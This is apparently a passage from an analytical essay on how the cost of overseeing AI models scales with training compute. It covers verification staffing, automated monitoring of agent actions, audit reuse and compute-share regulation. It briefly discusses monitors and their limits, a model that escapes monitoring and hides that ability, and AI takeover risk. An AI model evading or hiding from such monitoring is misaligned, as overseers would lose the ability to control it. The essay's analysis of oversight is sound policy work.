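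The table also shows that b has to be known precisely, because the ratio more than doubles in five years if b is above about 1.09. The chip surveys gave an exponent of roughly 1 when comparing years and 1.1 when comparing small projects with large ones, so even two decades of records can't show whether the exponent for chips is above or below 1.09. The high ratios in the table are based on what it would cost to keep understanding constant. A laboratory facing a ratio of 170% would almost certainly accept a poorer explanation, so actual spending could be far lower.

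Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year for five more years. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend runs will reach about nine months around 2027, after which lengthening them further probably won't be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would drop to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. Chip supply could then limit growth, since the computing power sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Laboratories have outpaced that growth by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. They can keep doing so for a while, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025.

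If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the ratio at b = 1.2 would reach about 38% in five years instead of 75%. Slower growth would not lower the exponent, but it would give researchers more time to find a method with a lower one.

### How much automation has to supply

Increasing the number of people who check models is harder than increasing the number of chips. There is no good public data on how many people do this work at AI companies over time, so we have to try several growth rates. If the work of checking grows in proportion to training compute, fivefold a year, and each person can do as much as now, the number of people would also have to grow fivefold a year.

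Chip verification teams grew 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022. At that rate, a team would be 1.35 times as large after five years, and automation would have to do 99.96% of the work. If the team doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large, and automation would have to do 99%. Intel's Pentium 4 team grew from 10 to about 70 people in roughly two years. Even if a laboratory kept up that pace for five years, automation would have to do about 96% of the work.

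The burden is much lighter if labor grows more slowly than compute. At an exponent of 0.5, a team that doubled every year could do more than half of the work itself. Chip verification labor grew as only about the 0.2 power of the number of gates. If AI checking labor had the same exponent relative to training compute, a team five times as large would be enough after five years. But chip companies achieved that exponent partly through automation and reuse, so using it to argue that AI checking needs little automation would be double counting.

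Anthropic already automates nearly all of the routine reading of what AI agents do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's September figures, describes two monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. The other reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look. About 50 of those go to people.

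Reading those 50 transcripts at half an hour each takes 25 hours, less than one person's working week. If agent activity grew fivefold a year for five years and people kept reviewing the same share of flagged transcripts, they would have to read about 156,000 a week, which would take nearly 2,000 full-time reviewers. If they still read only 50 a week, they would see one flagged transcript in 6 million. That could be adequate if the system ranks transcripts well, but people would have very little evidence to tell whether it does.

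Agent activity may well grow faster than fivefold. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. That can't continue for long, but three months at this rate would be eightfold growth, more than training compute grows in a year.

### Whether checking is becoming automatic as fast as building

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. To produce the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people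 and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. The investigator and the grader could share a tendency to overrate what Claude does, so the rapid rise is more convincing than the exact 26%.

The figure covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show whether checking lags behind building. A simple model shows why that would matter. Let x be the share of building that AI leads and y the share of checking that AI leads, and suppose AI-led work takes no human time. If the company keeps its builders busy by attempting more, and the amount of checking grows in proportion, then

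checkers needed per builder = original number × (1 − y) / (1 − x).

With AI leading 26% of building and none of the checking, the company needs 35% more checkers per builder. If AI led 90% of building but only 50% of checking, the company would need five times as many checkers per builder. If the two shares stayed equal as they rose, the staffing ratio would not change.

There is evidence on both sides. Monitoring systems read far more transcripts than people could, so the reading part of checking may be ahead of much of the work of building models, but judging what the evidence means seems to be behind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The models had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, which made the tests less informative,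 so Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of 16 staff members it surveyed.

Building models is easier to automate than understanding them, because a program can often score the result. It can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, but there is no such score for an explanation of a model's motives. I therefore expect automated building to stay ahead for now, although AI auditors could practice on a benchmark with many planted faults.

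Faster development also leaves less time for each audit. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If the company had to repeat an audit after every fixed gain in capability, it would need to do about twice as many audits a year, each in about half the time.

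### When capability grows and training compute does not

All these projections use training compute to measure how much there is to oversee, which may be a mistake. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times that. A commenter replying to backslashN on a forum points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Even so, a company can apparently release much stronger models without much more training compute, the ratio's denominator.

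This can raise the ratio even when the exponent looks safe. Suppose the cost of oversight depends on how capable a model is. Let E be the factor by which better algorithms have multiplied the value of each unit of compute. Then

oversight cost = a × (C × E)ᵇ

oversight ratio = a × Cᵇ⁻¹ × Eᵇ.

If training compute stays flat while E grows, the ratio rises for any b above zero. For example, if training compute stays at 10²⁶ operations and E triples every year, E is 243 after five years. A ratio that starts at 15% then grows to about 36 times training compute at b = 1, and about 12 times at b = 0.8.

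The cost of some tools, however, depends on the network's size and not on what it can do. If developers trained a better model with the same number of layers and the same width, a set of autoencoders with the same dictionaries would cost the same. That set might miss more of what the better model had learned, but a developer with a fixed list of questions might not care. Actual costs probably fall between these cases, and they will differ from tool to tool.

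Reinforcement learning gives the best examples of capability changing independently of the usual measures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their losses after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings differed between models, so small gaps mean little. An auditor could perhaps reuse much of one Sonnet's concept map for the other two, but would have to study again how each model pursues a goal.

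Pretraining loss is not an obvious replacement for compute, partly because it can also move too fast. METR estimates that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in measures of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR staff member still calls loss much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for so much of the recent acceleration.

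Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 at 10²⁵. If many improvements work like this, fixing compute at 10²⁶ operations would also slow some algorithmic progress, and my illustration of steady tripling would be too pessimistic.

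Whether a cost looks affordable also depends on what it is compared with. At the price estimated earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million, or roughly 0.6% of the almost $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Oversight at 36 times the cost of the run would come to $8 billion. That would be absurd as a share of the training cost, but it would be 20% of the company's annual compute spending, and a society that was worried enough could require it.

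Legal thresholds have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below that threshold in just over two years, and a developer could then reach it without crossing the threshold. backslashN raises a related worry, that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could fail once dangerous models need only small clusters.

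### Reuse, release schedules and rising stakes

The ratio for a single model can also differ a lot from the ratio for a family of models. Suppose a full audit costs 15% of the original training run, a company releases n versions of the model, and a share r of the first audit carries over to each later one. The total is

15% × (1 + (n − 1) × (1 − r)).

With four versions and no reuse, the audits cost 60% of the original run. If 80% of the work carries over, they cost 24%. That much reuse is plausible for tools such as autoencoders, which by one measure worked nearly as well on the assistant version of Gemma 2 as on the base version. It is less plausible for conclusions about behavior. Even small changes to seL4 could take a lot of work to reverify, and the changes further training makes to a model are much harder to trace.

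A company that releases models often can run out of time to evaluate them before it runs out of money. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that released a new version every month would have its evaluators at work almost all the time, and with more than 13 versions a year it would need a second team. It could instead do a full audit only when a version has changed by more than some threshold, but then it would need a reliable way to measure change.

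The stakes have a more direct effect on how much testing is needed. To have 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in less than a fraction f of tasks, an auditor needs about 3/f test runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many runs, but reducing f tenfold takes ten times as many. To keep the expected number of harmful incidents constant while its models do ten times as many tasks, a company has to reduce f tenfold. If each incident could also do ten times as much harm, f has to fall a hundredfold to keep the expected harm constant.

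This effect adds to the scaling exponent. Suppose the compute for one test run grows as the 0.5 power of training compute, because it depends on the number of parameters. If the number of runs also has to grow as the 0.5 power, because larger models are in wider use, the total exponent is 1. If the number of runs has to grow in proportion to training compute, the total exponent is 1.5. The exponent for a single run therefore understates how fast the total compute for testing grows. Extra runs also don't help with faults that every copy of an auditor misses, so past some point developers have to spend the money on a different kind of check.

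### Rules about spending and rules about results

A fixed share is the easiest rule to write. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chip-hours without deciding what it means to understand a model.

Compute is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家. In the July week when safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes. As with the one-third proposal, a company could meet a required share just by running more tests.

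Dean and Larsen propose a variant that limits building instead of requiring checking. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and capabilities work could use no more than 15% of the compute. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up stronger rules.

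In one example of a company that shifts compute away from capabilities, most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total. Research other than capabilities work rises from 4% to 11%. A cap therefore allows more time for oversight but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

A cap has a practical advantage over a minimum, though. In a supplement to their proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is tolerable when the example company reports 64% for capabilities research, but it is larger than the entire amount required by a rule to spend at least 4% on something else.

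It also matters what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. That approach suits a cap on capabilities work, but much interpretability research also helps developers improve their models. For example, a study of odd replies in Russian led Anthropic to faulty training data. A broad definition could count such research against the cap and give companies a reason to do less of it.

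A share that rises with risk fits the economics better. By the stopping rule for chips, more checking is worthwhile when a missed fault would do more harm, so a model that could help design a weapon deserves more checking than one that summarizes emails. But the risk has to be measured before the budget is set, largely with the kinds of audits the budget pays for. A company that does little checking may find little risk and so qualify to keep doing little. The share would therefore have to depend on something outsiders can observe without a deep audit. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes basing limits on a combination of a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the development of new systems AI does. Final capabilities are the easiest of these to test from outside, while a model that is good at escaping monitoring might also be good at hiding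 that ability.

Pachocki proposes judging results instead of spending. This would reward cheaper methods and, if the limits track capability, handle algorithmic progress better than any rule based on a share of training compute. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

Judging results is hard even with unusual access. METR found that much of the redacted evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Deciding whether a company understands its models well enough would probably be harder still. The most concrete test available is the rate at which auditors find planted faults, but a company could learn to do well on that test without getting better at finding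 natural faults.

I think results should still decide whether a company may proceed, with a spending minimum as a temporary safeguard while the tests are weak. The spending figures would also help inspectors interpret the results. If a company spends heavily and still fails, more money probably won't help, and the company should stop at the limit until someone finds a better method. If a company passes while spending almost nothing, inspectors should first suspect that the test is too weak.
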